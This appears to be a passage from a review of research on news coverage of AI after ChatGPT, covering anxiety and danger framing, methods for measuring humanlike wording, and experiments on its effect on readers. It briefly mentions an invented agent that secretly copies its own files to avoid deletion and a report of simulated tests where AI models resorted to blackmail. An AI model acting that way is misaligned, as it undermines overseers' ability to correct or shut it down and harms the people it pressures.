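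Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI had to cover it in a hurry. Coverage did become more anxious at the three regional papers where it grew fastest, and calmer at *The Guardian*, *Le Monde* and *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, where it grew less. The Spanish regional paper *La Voz de Galicia* is an exception. It had followed AI closely before ChatGPT and wrote about it through local people and institutions, which gave it the lowest anxiety index of the ten papers. Yet its index rose by 59.41 percent, although its coverage less than doubled.

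### Testing the index

The regional result is the study's most striking, but it rests on very few headlines. Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge the imbalance, and readers can calculate its severity from the growth ratios they published.

| Regional newspaper | Headlines before ChatGPT | Headlines after | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La Voz de Galicia* | 79 | 156 | +59.41% |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | 10 | 107 | +49.53% |
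| *Münchner Merkur* | 5 | 188 | +19.48% |
| *Manchester Evening News* | 1 | 27 | +16.17% |
| All five, with *Ouest France* | about 100 | about 480 | +61.41% |

The "before" figure for the *Manchester Evening News* is the score of a single headline. The regional group's average rose by more than that of any of the four papers listed because the mix of papers changed. *Ouest France*, the fifth paper, published too few headlines to account for the difference. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest index before the launch, supplied over three quarters of the regional headlines in the first period and about a third in the second, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style.

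It is also doubtful that the nine features measure one thing. McDonald's omega estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from something its parts share. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. Sanguinetti and Palomo reached 0.587 after dropping five other features to raise the figure. One of the nine they kept, the scarcity of named people and places, tended to fall as the others rose. A noisy measure can still give a usable average over hundreds of headlines, as for the national papers, but not over five or ten. The index is also the sum of three components that are uncorrelated by design, so two headlines can have the same score for unrelated reasons.

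The largest difficulty is that the index assumes anxious coverage is distorted without testing whether it is. In the published peer review, one reviewer asked why news and public opinion about AI differ. Sanguinetti and Palomo answered that AI anxiety accounts for the gap because it focuses on "the wrong conceptualization of what AI is and can be". But the calculation does not compare headlines with the facts. Under GPT-4o's question about dangerous uses, an accurate headline about a fraud committed with a cloned voice would count the same as an invented one. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), who analyzed nearly 70,000 AI headlines for alarmist language, likewise started from the view that public fear is out of proportion to what AI can do. To separate distortion from warranted worry, researchers would need an outside standard, such as later events or experts' ratings of the same claims.

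The index also misses part of the alien frame, because none of its nine features records whether a headline calls AI mysterious or says that its makers do not understand it. The headline on Roose's column would score for the pronoun "me", but software looking for AI as the doer would probably not flag it, because its grammatical subject is the conversation, not the chatbot.

The same study also used software to sort headlines into positive and negative, a simpler measure that is easier to interpret. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, but positive sentiment fell by 26.46 percent after the release and negative sentiment rose by 58.84 percent. The researchers distrusted this kind of sorting and questioned how to classify headlines such as "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?"

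### More danger, mostly from people using AI

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied whole articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that are free to read, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. Earlier studies had relied heavily on *The New York Times*, which relatively few people read. The sample contains 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI, from the same twelve months that Sanguinetti and Palomo covered.

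Software labeled the sentences with "semantic frames", which are types of situation with roles to fill, rather than news frames. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out the frames connected with danger, such as warnings, weapons, theft and risk. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Part of that rise may only reflect a closer focus on AI, since the average number of AI mentions per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8, and a danger frame is more likely to appear when there are more sentences to label. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, a measure that does not depend on the number of sentences.

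Two of the researchers then read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. In the rest, AI either helped against a danger or had no clear connection with it. Much of the increase came from sentences about people using AI as a tool for specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in schools. Sentences that mentioned "AI risks" without naming any roughly doubled.

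The warning frame grew most, becoming about three times as common. Part of this increase reflects events. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May Hinton left Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers. Reporters who wrote "experts warn" that spring were often describing warnings that experts had just made. Sentences about AI also mentioned statements and people in leadership positions more often. The growing alarm therefore came partly from the people reporters quoted, and a count of frames can't separate their influence from that of reporters.

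Extinction and loss of control remained a small part of the news about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the aftermath of the extinction statement. GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into categories. Of these articles, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 percent mentioned legal risks such as bias and invasions of privacy, and 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks, which included AI systems that escape control or act against human interests. The share mentioning existential risks was 9.1 percent in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent in left-leaning ones.

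These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o matched the human coders only moderately well across all the categories, and Allaham and colleagues reported results only for the six where it found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found. The ranking is probably still right because the gap between 50 and 7 percent is so large. Ryazanov and colleagues also found little change in the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human tasks as well as people. In the year around ChatGPT's launch, that share was about 1.9 percent both before and after the launch.

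### Tool, speaker or force of nature

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences placing AI in a human role, such as thinker or speaker, fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent after ChatGPT's release. The share should have risen if the Sydney story had set the pattern for reporters. More than a fifth of such sentences before the release came from articles showing what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age, a cliché of summer 2022, when image generators were a novelty. After the release, the typical humanlike phrase was "AI said".

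Although the share fell, readers may have seen much more of this language than before, because the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. The method also undercounts this language because it misses pronouns and sentences that do not name AI. The two people who checked the results agreed on how strongly a sentence humanized AI in 65 percent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 percent of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the checkers' training. One, a computer scientist, tended to treat a phrase such as "the AI learns" as a technical term, while the other, a social scientist, more often saw a human comparison.

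Reporters in Singapore also seldom described chatbots as having minds. Researchers there hand-coded 336 articles about chatbots, virtual assistants and similar software, published on three news websites between 2001 and September 2023. Only 6.5 percent of the articles described such a system as having or showing emotions. Descriptions of it as autonomous, a central element of the alien frame, fell from 12.1 percent of articles up to 2022 to 2.9 percent in 2023. Comparisons with a companion also fell. Coverage became less favorable, with 55.4 percent of articles positive up to 2022 and 70.5 percent neutral in 2023. Articles mainly about regulation and responsibility rose from 2.2 to 12.4 percent, and those about risk reached 19 percent.

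Singapore is unusual in that its government owns or supports the companies behind the three websites and has invested heavily in AI, so editors may have had reasons to describe the technology as a useful tool. The researchers also searched for words such as "chatbot" and "virtual assistant", which tend to find stories about products. But ownership does not explain why the same websites wrote more about risk and less about autonomy within the same period. In both this study and Ryazanov and colleagues', coverage expressed more worry without becoming more anthropomorphic, which supports treating mind and stakes as separate scales.

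Reporters can also separate AI from its makers without giving it a mind, by writing as though nobody could stop it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release about their article, summarizes the recurring idea as "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI will certainly transform society but nobody knows how. The newspapers did not simply repeat the industry's hype, since they showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the technology. But Magalhães argued that they still served large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He said they should arguably have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies develop and introduce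 it.

All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. These comparisons make the stakes sound as high as Harari did, but readers know that people built the bomb and that governments can negotiate over it. Treaties and inspections are an obvious remedy for a reader who thinks of AI as a weapon, but not for one who thinks of it as an alien visitor. The extinction statement, which mentions nuclear war, is closer to the weapon comparison than to the alien one.

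### Pictures of people

Critics such as Better Images of AI, a British nonprofit, argue that photographs of humanoid robots above articles about software mislead readers and hide the people responsible. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, checked how common such pictures are in six German national newspapers and magazines. They coded 818 images from articles mainly about AI, 150 from 2019 and 668 from the year after ChatGPT's release.

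People made up 44 percent of the items pictured in 2019 and 45 percent in the later year. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that once journalists could use ChatGPT themselves, they began to picture AI as an everyday program. The remaining robots were more stereotyped, with 97 percent of them humanoid, up from 80 percent. But robots made up only 8 percent of the items pictured with stories about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

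The people in the photographs were usually the protagonists of the article, often scientists or managers. Unlike the alien image, a picture of a chief executive makes it clear that people made the technology. Over the same years, however, journalists wrote about AI with more concern. Coders found risks in the headline, image or introduction for 26 percent of the images in 2019 and 39 percent later. Mentions of opportunities fell from 47 to 40 percent, but that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

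Germany's serious newspapers are not typical of the press as a whole. British tabloids often illustrated AI stories with the Terminator, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues left tabloids out of their study because they found few illustrated AI articles in them. The study also recorded the subject of each picture but not its style, so a photograph of a scientist lit in menacing blue counted the same as an ordinary portrait.

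### Why North American news is more cautious

Most of these studies cover one country or compare one period with another. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares regions, which helps to separate journalists' habits from the technology they describe, because chatbots became available in much of the world within a short time. The corpus contains 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 were a comparison group, drawn from articles that matched a search for "AI" but were mainly about something else.

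Piper and Pearman had two language models read each article and state its moral in one sentence. The models then reduced the moral to keywords and judged whether the article was positive, neutral or negative. Keywords such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "accountability" marked a cautionary story, and ones such as "progress", "growth" and "opportunity" marked a story about innovation. People who checked a sample found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, though the most common keywords often differed between the two models.

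North American news was the most cautionary. Words like "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were distinctive of its morals, and "collaboration" and "prosperity" were rarer there than elsewhere. A cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points more common in its AI articles than in those from the other regions. But North American articles were more negative in general. The estimated chance that an AI article was negative was 33.1 percent in North America and between 12.8 and 14.7 percent elsewhere. For the comparison articles it was 40.8 percent in North America and between 14.9 and 24.5 percent elsewhere, so North American newspapers were less negative in their AI articles than in the comparison group. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

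The researchers concluded that general negativity in North American news explains most of the caution about AI. This is plausible, but their adjustment for it may remove too much. They asked the models whether each story represented *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally. An article that portrays AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral for the same reason, so controlling for the portrayal removes part of the concern they wanted to measure. It is also unclear what the models' ratings measured for articles on other subjects, so the comparison group is weaker evidence about North American news as a whole than the figures suggest.

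The remaining 5 points came from India and especially China. After the adjustment, Middle Eastern papers were about as cautious as North American ones. One of the two Chinese sources, *China Daily*, supplied 700 of the region's 1,686 AI articles. The Communist Party controls the paper, so it has little freedom to portray a national priority as a story of greed. The gap between regions may therefore reflect limits on criticism in some countries as much as American pessimism, and it doesn't show which newspapers described AI more accurately.

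The tone of North American coverage also varied by subject. AI stories about politics were the most negative, followed by those about media, entertainment and law, while stories about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more favorable. A uniform habit of negative reporting would not produce that pattern, and a long-standing habit cannot explain why danger became more prominent on the same news sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

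## How humanlike language about AI is measured in news text

Critics of AI journalism usually argue from examples. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a commentary on the press, objects to the NBC News headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts" because it draws attention away from the company that built the chatbot. Such examples show that reporters write this way, but not how often. Researchers who have counted humanlike wording in AI news have reported figures from 0.8 to 88 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and how they counted it.

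### Guessing the missing pronoun

English singular pronouns separate people from things, since a person is "he" or "she" and a thing is "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built a measure on that difference. Their software finds a sentence that mentions a technical system and hides the words that name it. A language model trained to fill in missing words then gives each possible word a probability of belonging in the gap. The researchers add up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her" to get P(human), and those of "it" and "its" to get P(non-human). The sentence's score is

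A = log [ P(human) / P(non-human) ]

where "log" is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human ones are about 2.7 times as likely. Below 0, "it" is the better fit. The AnthroScore of a whole text or collection is the average over its sentences.

Two headlines about the invented agent that copied its own files illustrate the calculation, with made-up probabilities. "Remorseful AI owns up to secret copy" becomes "___ owns up to secret copy". If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.20, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.03, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10, and the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, is 2.3. "Engineers test AI on mock web service" becomes "Engineers test ___ on mock web service". If "him" and "her" together get 0.01 and "it" gets 0.20, the ratio is 0.05 and the score is −3.0. The average for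 the pair is −0.35, slightly on the non-human side, although one headline is about a machine's remorse.

The software also handles the first headline poorly, because it hides the whole noun phrase before scoring, including "Remorseful", the headline's most humanlike word. "AI tried to save itself from deletion" would probably score even lower for humanlikeness, because "itself" fits "it" much better than "he" or "she".

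Cheng and colleagues scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers for humanlike language, and did the same for the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited those papers. The news text scored higher than the abstracts overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. It also scored higher than the abstracts of the cited papers alone. Humanlike wording in the abstracts increased between 2007 and 2023, but the researchers found no significant trend in the headlines. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool".

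One text can score higher than another while both scores are low. In a random sample of 300 sentences drawn to check the method, the average was −3.28, meaning that a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. The news evidence is also narrow for the number of articles. The main search covered eight words, including "system", "model" and "algorithm" but not "AI" itself, and found about 3,000 uses of them in the news text, compared with roughly 950,000 in the abstracts. Every article cited a research paper, so the sample leans toward science news.

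To check the scores, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences without seeing the software's ratings. The sentences they judged humanlike tended to score above average. But "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" also scored high, even though its writer was denying that the machine has a mind. Sentences about not thinking are normally about people, so the model predicts a human in the gap.

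Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) gave AnthroScore a harder test in *AnthroSet*, using 600 sentences from research abstracts, chosen to cover several kinds of humanlike wording and labeled by hand. They counted a score above 1 as "humanlike" and one below −1 as the opposite. On sentences with humanlike verbs and adjectives, AnthroScore gave no false alarms but missed most of the real cases. It flagged 11 percent of phrases that give AI a human role, such as "AI coach", and 2 percent of possessives such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". The software had usually hidden the humanlike words along with the AI's name. Hiding only "ChatGPT" raised the figure for possessives to just 12 percent, because no ordinary pronoun fits before "'s". An older program, which accepts any word in the gap and was trained on nineteenth-century writing about machines, flagged 78 percent of the possessives.

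The test is somewhat unfair to AnthroScore, which its developers used mainly to compare the average scores of large collections of text. A measure that misses many cases can still rank two collections correctly if it misses similar cases in both. That condition is doubtful for headlines and abstracts, which differ in grammar as well as tone.

### Finding who does what

A dependency parser is software that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, including which noun is the subject of which verb. In "ChatGPT told a student that the essay was weak", it marks "ChatGPT" as the subject of "told". A researcher can use it to collect the sentences in which an AI system does something, across thousands of articles. But "ChatGPT crashed" and "ChatGPT lied" have the same grammatical structure, so somebody still has to decide, by reading or with a list of verbs, that only the second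 is humanlike.

Verwilghen (2025) applied both methods to news in *When Algorithms ‘Think’*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University. Parsing covered 8,062 articles and 50,900 sentences, while AnthroScore covered 919 articles and 1,000 sentences. Verwilghen sorted humanlike language into five types: established, behavioral, cognitive, emotional and social. Parsing mostly picked up active wording, in which AI does things, while AnthroScore could classify subtler and more metaphorical cases. Because the samples differ so much in size, the thesis is better evidence of the kinds of wording each method finds than of which method finds more.

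The difference follows from how the methods work. A search for AI as the subject misses "The developers tricked the system into believing the lies", an example from Lonke and colleagues, even though only something with beliefs can be tricked. It would also miss "The users were deceived by the model", because the grammatical subject is "the users". Such a search can miss a large share of humanlike language, since AI was the subject in only 55 percent of the sentences that Cheng and colleagues classed as strongly humanlike and the object in the rest.

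Searches for names also miss the pronouns that reporters often use after a first mention, as in "it said" or even "he said". de Haan (2025), in *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, another Utrecht thesis, combined parsing with software that links pronouns to the names they stand for. De Haan compared 23,000 news articles with 3.4 million tweets from 2020 to 2024, focusing on ChatGPT. Twitter users described AI in markedly more human terms than journalists did, often with the verbs "know", "say" and "think" and with gendered pronouns, most of them male. Humanlike wording in the news was more restrained and tied to particular events. The impression that everyone talks about chatbots as people may therefore come as much from social media as from newspapers.

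Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) also used a parser in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, and selected the 1,631 that were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The parser found 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject. Human coders then judged whether each sentence presented the model as an agent, meaning something that acts by itself, and whether it attributed a mind to the model. For the second judgment, they used a published dictionary of words related to the mind.

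By this measure, 45.5 percent of the articles about language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 percent described it as thinking, knowing or something similar. The coders found no sentences that attributed feelings to a model. This is surprising, because *The New York Times* was one of the outlets, and in 2023 it published Kevin Roose's account of a chatbot that declared its love. Part of the reason may be that the subject of a sentence like "it told me it loved me" is a pronoun.

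Mental wording was more common than expected in *The New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, but did not differ by region. Caution about AI did differ by region in Piper and Pearman's study, which is another reason to measure mind and stakes on separate scales. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that humanlike wording did not always flatter the industry, as some writers used it to insult chatbots by calling them "bullshitters". Only about 6 percent of the sentences explicitly denied that a model was an agent.

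### Verbs that are only partly human

Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two colleagues studied how news writers use mental verbs, which name states or activities of the mind, with "AI" and "ChatGPT". Their article appeared in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025. According to News From The States, the researchers were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even "learns" did not always imply that the technology was like a person.

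A program that counts every mental verb next to "AI" will report more humanlike language than a human reader would, because it ignores context. "The filter learns from messages that users mark as spam" describes a statistical program being updated, and most readers will take it that way. "The chatbot has learned to resent its makers" uses the same verb to attribute a grudge. "AI needs more electricity" makes no stronger claim about a mind than "the car needs fuel", but the program would count it too.

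Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, divided this difference of degree into categories. They collected 49 articles about AI from BBC News, *The New York Times* and the technology site *The Register* in May and June 2023, and compared them with 603 research abstracts. Three students labeled every sentence that made a claim, and a senior academic settled disagreements. Wording that an expert would take as a metaphor but a novice might take literally, such as "the model learnt", counted as ambiguous, while wording such as "the model understands", "says" or "knows" counted as explicit.

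In the news articles, 17.2 percent of the claims were ambiguously humanlike and 7.3 percent explicitly so. In the abstracts, the figures were 19.8 and 2.9 percent. Humanlike wording was almost as common overall in research as in the news (22.7 against 24.5 percent), and the news differed mainly in using more of the explicit kind. This partly supports the gap between news and research that AnthroScore found, though these figures come from full articles rather than headlines. The sample is small, and the researchers did not calculate how often the students agreed, because they regarded differences of judgment as part of the subject. AnthroScore matched the hand-made labels poorly, with a correlation of only 0.19 on a test set of abstracts.

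### Why the counts disagree

The studies disagree partly because they examined different parts of articles. Cheng and colleagues scored headlines and opening lines, whereas the studies by Shardlow and colleagues and by Nguyen and Wischnewski covered full articles. Headline writers have room for only a few words and want an actor and a verb, so they prefer "Grok issues apology" to "Company publishes text that its chatbot generated", though the article itself may explain the matter properly. Headlines are therefore a poor guide to how journalists write, but because many people read only the headline, they may be a fair guide to what the public sees.

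Results also depend on which verbs count as humanlike, and researchers do not always follow their own rules. When Cheng and colleagues labeled sentences by hand, they decided that describing a model as learning patterns from data was not humanlike. Yet "learn" was among the verbs most typical of high AnthroScores in research abstracts. A search for mental verbs would probably miss the NBC headline about Grok, because "issues" is not a mental verb, even though issuing an apology implies remorse.

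"ChatGPT said" is the hardest case to classify. Shardlow and colleagues counted "says" as explicitly humanlike, while a study of mental verbs leaves it out because speaking is not a state of mind. Ryazanov and colleagues counted AI as a speaker, but their search pattern matched only names such as "AI" and "the AI", not "ChatGPT". Even so, sentences in which AI made a statement or gave a reply grew from about 11 percent of their humanlike sentences before ChatGPT's release to about 26 percent afterward. When they looked separately at sentences about ChatGPT, its most common roles mostly involved communication.

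The finding that a smaller share of sentences put AI in a human role after ChatGPT's release is not good evidence that humanlike language as a whole became a smaller part of AI news. Reporters may have begun to write "ChatGPT said" where they would earlier have written "the AI said".

It is probably best to count plain speech verbs such as "said" separately from other humanlike language. There is a reasonable case for leaving "said" out altogether, since newspapers also write that a report said something, and readers don't take this to mean that the report has a mind. But a chatbot, unlike a report, answers questions in the first person, so "said" may suggest more when it is used of a chatbot. A separate count also keeps "said" apart from "admitted", which implies that the speaker knew the truth and had been holding it back.

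The last source of disagreement is how researchers calculate percentages. The same wording can produce very different percentages depending on whether they count sentences or articles, and which articles they include in the total.

| Study | What counted | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | Any humanlike wording, including "learnt" | News articles about AI | 88% |
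| Shardlow and colleagues | Explicit wording, such as "says" or "knows" | The same articles | 47% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Explicit wording | Claims in those articles | 7.3% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | A model presented as an agent | Articles mainly about language models | 45.5% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | A model presented as having a mind | The same articles | 8.8% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | A model presented as having a mind | All articles about AI | 0.8% |
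| Ryazanov and colleagues | "AI" as thinker or speaker | Sentences that mention AI, after ChatGPT | 2.33% |

Nguyen and Wischnewski's 8.8 and 0.8 percent refer to the same set of about 144 articles. The gap in Shardlow and colleagues' study has a similar cause. They found explicit wording in 47 percent of news articles but in 7.3 percent of claims, because the articles contained about 15 claims each on average and a single "ChatGPT knows" was enough to put a whole article in the explicit group.

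The share of articles with humanlike language is the better measure of what readers take away if they remember one sentence, such as one in which a chatbot confesses, and forget the rest. One humanlike sentence among fifteen should make little difference if they instead form an impression from the article's overall tone. Aune, Mackiewicz and their colleagues left this question open, and SciTechDaily quotes their suggestion that future research could examine "whether or not infrequent usage has an outsized effect" on how people think about AI.

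## Experiments on humanlike wording, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, two large experiments that changed little except how humanlike the wording about AI was have found almost no effect on readers' opinions. Other experiments, most of which changed more than the wording, did find effects, but in different directions. Counts of humanlike phrases matter to the debate about AI risk only if the phrases affect readers. Critics of such language usually assume that they do, arguing that people who keep hearing that a program "understands" or "decides" will trust it too much, fear it for the wrong reasons or blame it for its makers' mistakes. Researchers had tested humanlike robots and voice assistants for years, but before 2024 they had hardly tested written descriptions of AI.

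### Choosing between two products

For *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, including self-driving vehicles, a language tutor and a program that gives legal recommendations. They wrote two descriptions of each, both under 80 words, one in humanlike language and one without it. The humanlike descriptions were of four kinds. Some described the product as having a mind, with verbs such as "know" or "believe", and some described it as choosing or monitoring things by itself. Others used words from biology, such as "neurons", or described users asking the product things and the product telling them things.

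The 954 participants saw the products in pairs of the same type. In each pair, the software randomly gave one product its humanlike description and the other its plain one. Participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give its users better results, or both.

Participants picked the humanlike description in 2,544 of the 4,985 choices about personal trust, or 51.0 percent, and in 50.9 percent of the choices about results. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, or slightly more because each person chose several times, so any average advantage for humanlike wording must be tiny. The team included Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of humanlike language about AI, so the result did not simply confirm what the researchers feared.

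Some products did better with humanlike wording, notably recommendation programs and personal assistants. In the first round of the study, the humanlike descriptions of those products used mental verbs, and participants chose them 56.5 percent of the time. The researchers then swapped the kinds of wording between products. Participants chose the mental-verb descriptions of tutors and shopping assistants only 49.8 percent of the time, while recommendation programs and personal assistants still did slightly better with humanlike wording, now of the "agent" kind. The advantage seems to have come more from the products than from the mental verbs.

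Because participants had to pick one product from each pair, the experiment measured relative trust. Many wrote that they distrusted both products and had chosen the one that could do less damage. One participant would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. A description that made readers slightly more nervous about AI in general might not have affected these choices. Some participants also did not realize that the plain descriptions were about AI, which is a practical problem for reporters who want to avoid humanlike words.

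### Blame after an accident

Wording may affect blame even if it does not affect trust. In an earlier experiment by the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, readers blamed a woman more for a restaurant fire, and assigned her more of the cost, when the text said she "toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025) ran a similar experiment with an AI system in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*.

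Students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. In the story, several people went to the hospital and one died. In one version, the program "tried to provide" accurate advice based on "what it knew", and then "made an error". In the other, a company had designed the program to give advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" the program. Students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100. The analysis excluded students who did not finish or could not retell the story, leaving 122 of 157.

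The average blame on the AI was almost the same in both groups, at 49.9 for the humanlike version and 49.1 for the other. Petersen and Almor found a difference only when they accounted for the students' self-reported experience with AI. Those with little experience blamed the AI more after reading the humanlike version, and those with more experience did not (p = 0.032). Their explanation, similar to Epley and colleagues' account of anthropomorphism, is that people adopt the picture suggested by the wording unless they already have an idea of how the program works.

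The evidence for this is weak. The researchers could not assign students to have more or less experience, so some other difference between the students may explain the result. With groups of 57 and 65 students and answers this varied, the experiment could reliably detect only average differences of at least about 18 points out of 100. Petersen and Almor also report that the humanlike version reduced blame on the company, which would matter in court. But this reduction appears only in a statistical model that lets the effect vary with experience, and the company's raw average blame was slightly higher in the humanlike version (72.1 against 69.3). The two versions also differed slightly in content, since only one stated that the program had made an error.

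### The same explainer in two versions

The most thorough test of wording alone is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Betty Li Hou, Sophie Hao, Sunoo Park and Tal Linzen. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 United States residents who spoke English as their main language and had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages and answered more questions. The researchers kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

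Four of the five reading packets were neutral explainers, with a humanlike and a plain version for each of two subjects. The packets on large language models drew on a Cloudflare web page, a magazine feature and an OpenAI announcement. The other two covered recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers edited the texts so that, in the plain versions, a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, or people use the model to perform a task instead of the model performing it by itself. In one humanlike passage, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

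Both versions of that passage describe the technology as a mystery to its makers, a central element of alien framing, so the experiment cannot show whether alien framing affects readers. It is also a mild test of motive framing, because the passage is a neutral explainer and does not describe a machine that schemes or wants to survive.

The fifth packet contained three unedited articles about the dangers of AI: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers included this packet to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views.

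The questions covered five subjects:

- **Blame.** Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies.
- **Loss of control.** They rated statements such as one that people may become unable to turn off advanced AI.
- **Jobs.** They judged whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would want it to, and whether it would replace human experts and human company.
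- **Safety testing.** They estimated how far testing can prevent harm.
- **Social impact.** They rated AI's effect on society from mostly positive to mostly negative.

The researchers turned the answers into 13 outcomes. The table shows the average change after reading for the three outcomes measured on five-point scales. A positive number means more agreement, more confidence or a more favorable view.

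| Question | Language models, humanlike | Language models, plain | Recommenders, humanlike | Recommenders, plain | Catastrophe articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Belief that people may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

Humanlike and plain versions of the same packet produced similar changes on all three questions, and readers of the explainers became slightly more favorable to AI with either wording. The catastrophe articles moved views of society and safety testing in the opposite direction.

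Agreement that people could lose control of AI fell in every group. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. It is easier to agree that people may rely too much on AI than that they may be unable to switch it off, so it is more useful to compare the groups with each other. Agreement fell much less among readers of the catastrophe articles than among the others, which suggests that the articles did make them more worried. Hou and colleagues classed this result as inconclusive because they compared each reader's answers before and after, rather than comparing readers of the catastrophe articles with readers of the explainers.

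What people read about also mattered more than how it was worded. Belief in loss of control fell by about 0.7 points among people who read about film and shopping recommendations and by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models. The largest difference between two wordings of the same packet was 0.12 points.

Two differences between the groups of readers could have distorted the comparison for language models. Before reading anything, the readers of the plain version happened to have a less favorable view of AI's effect on society (1.84 against 2.20), a gap almost as large as the change the catastrophe articles caused. Measuring each person's change in view removes most of that problem. The researchers also excluded more readers of the plain version (38 of 200 against 25 of 200). That may be chance, or the plain version may have been harder to understand, as Inie and colleagues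 found with some of their own plain descriptions.

### Evidence for no effect

Most experiments report a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. A high p-value does not show that there is no effect, because a small or noisy experiment will also produce one. Hou and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

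BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is no effect

A BF₁₀ of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. The inverse, BF₀₁, measures support for no effect. By the convention the researchers followed, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence.

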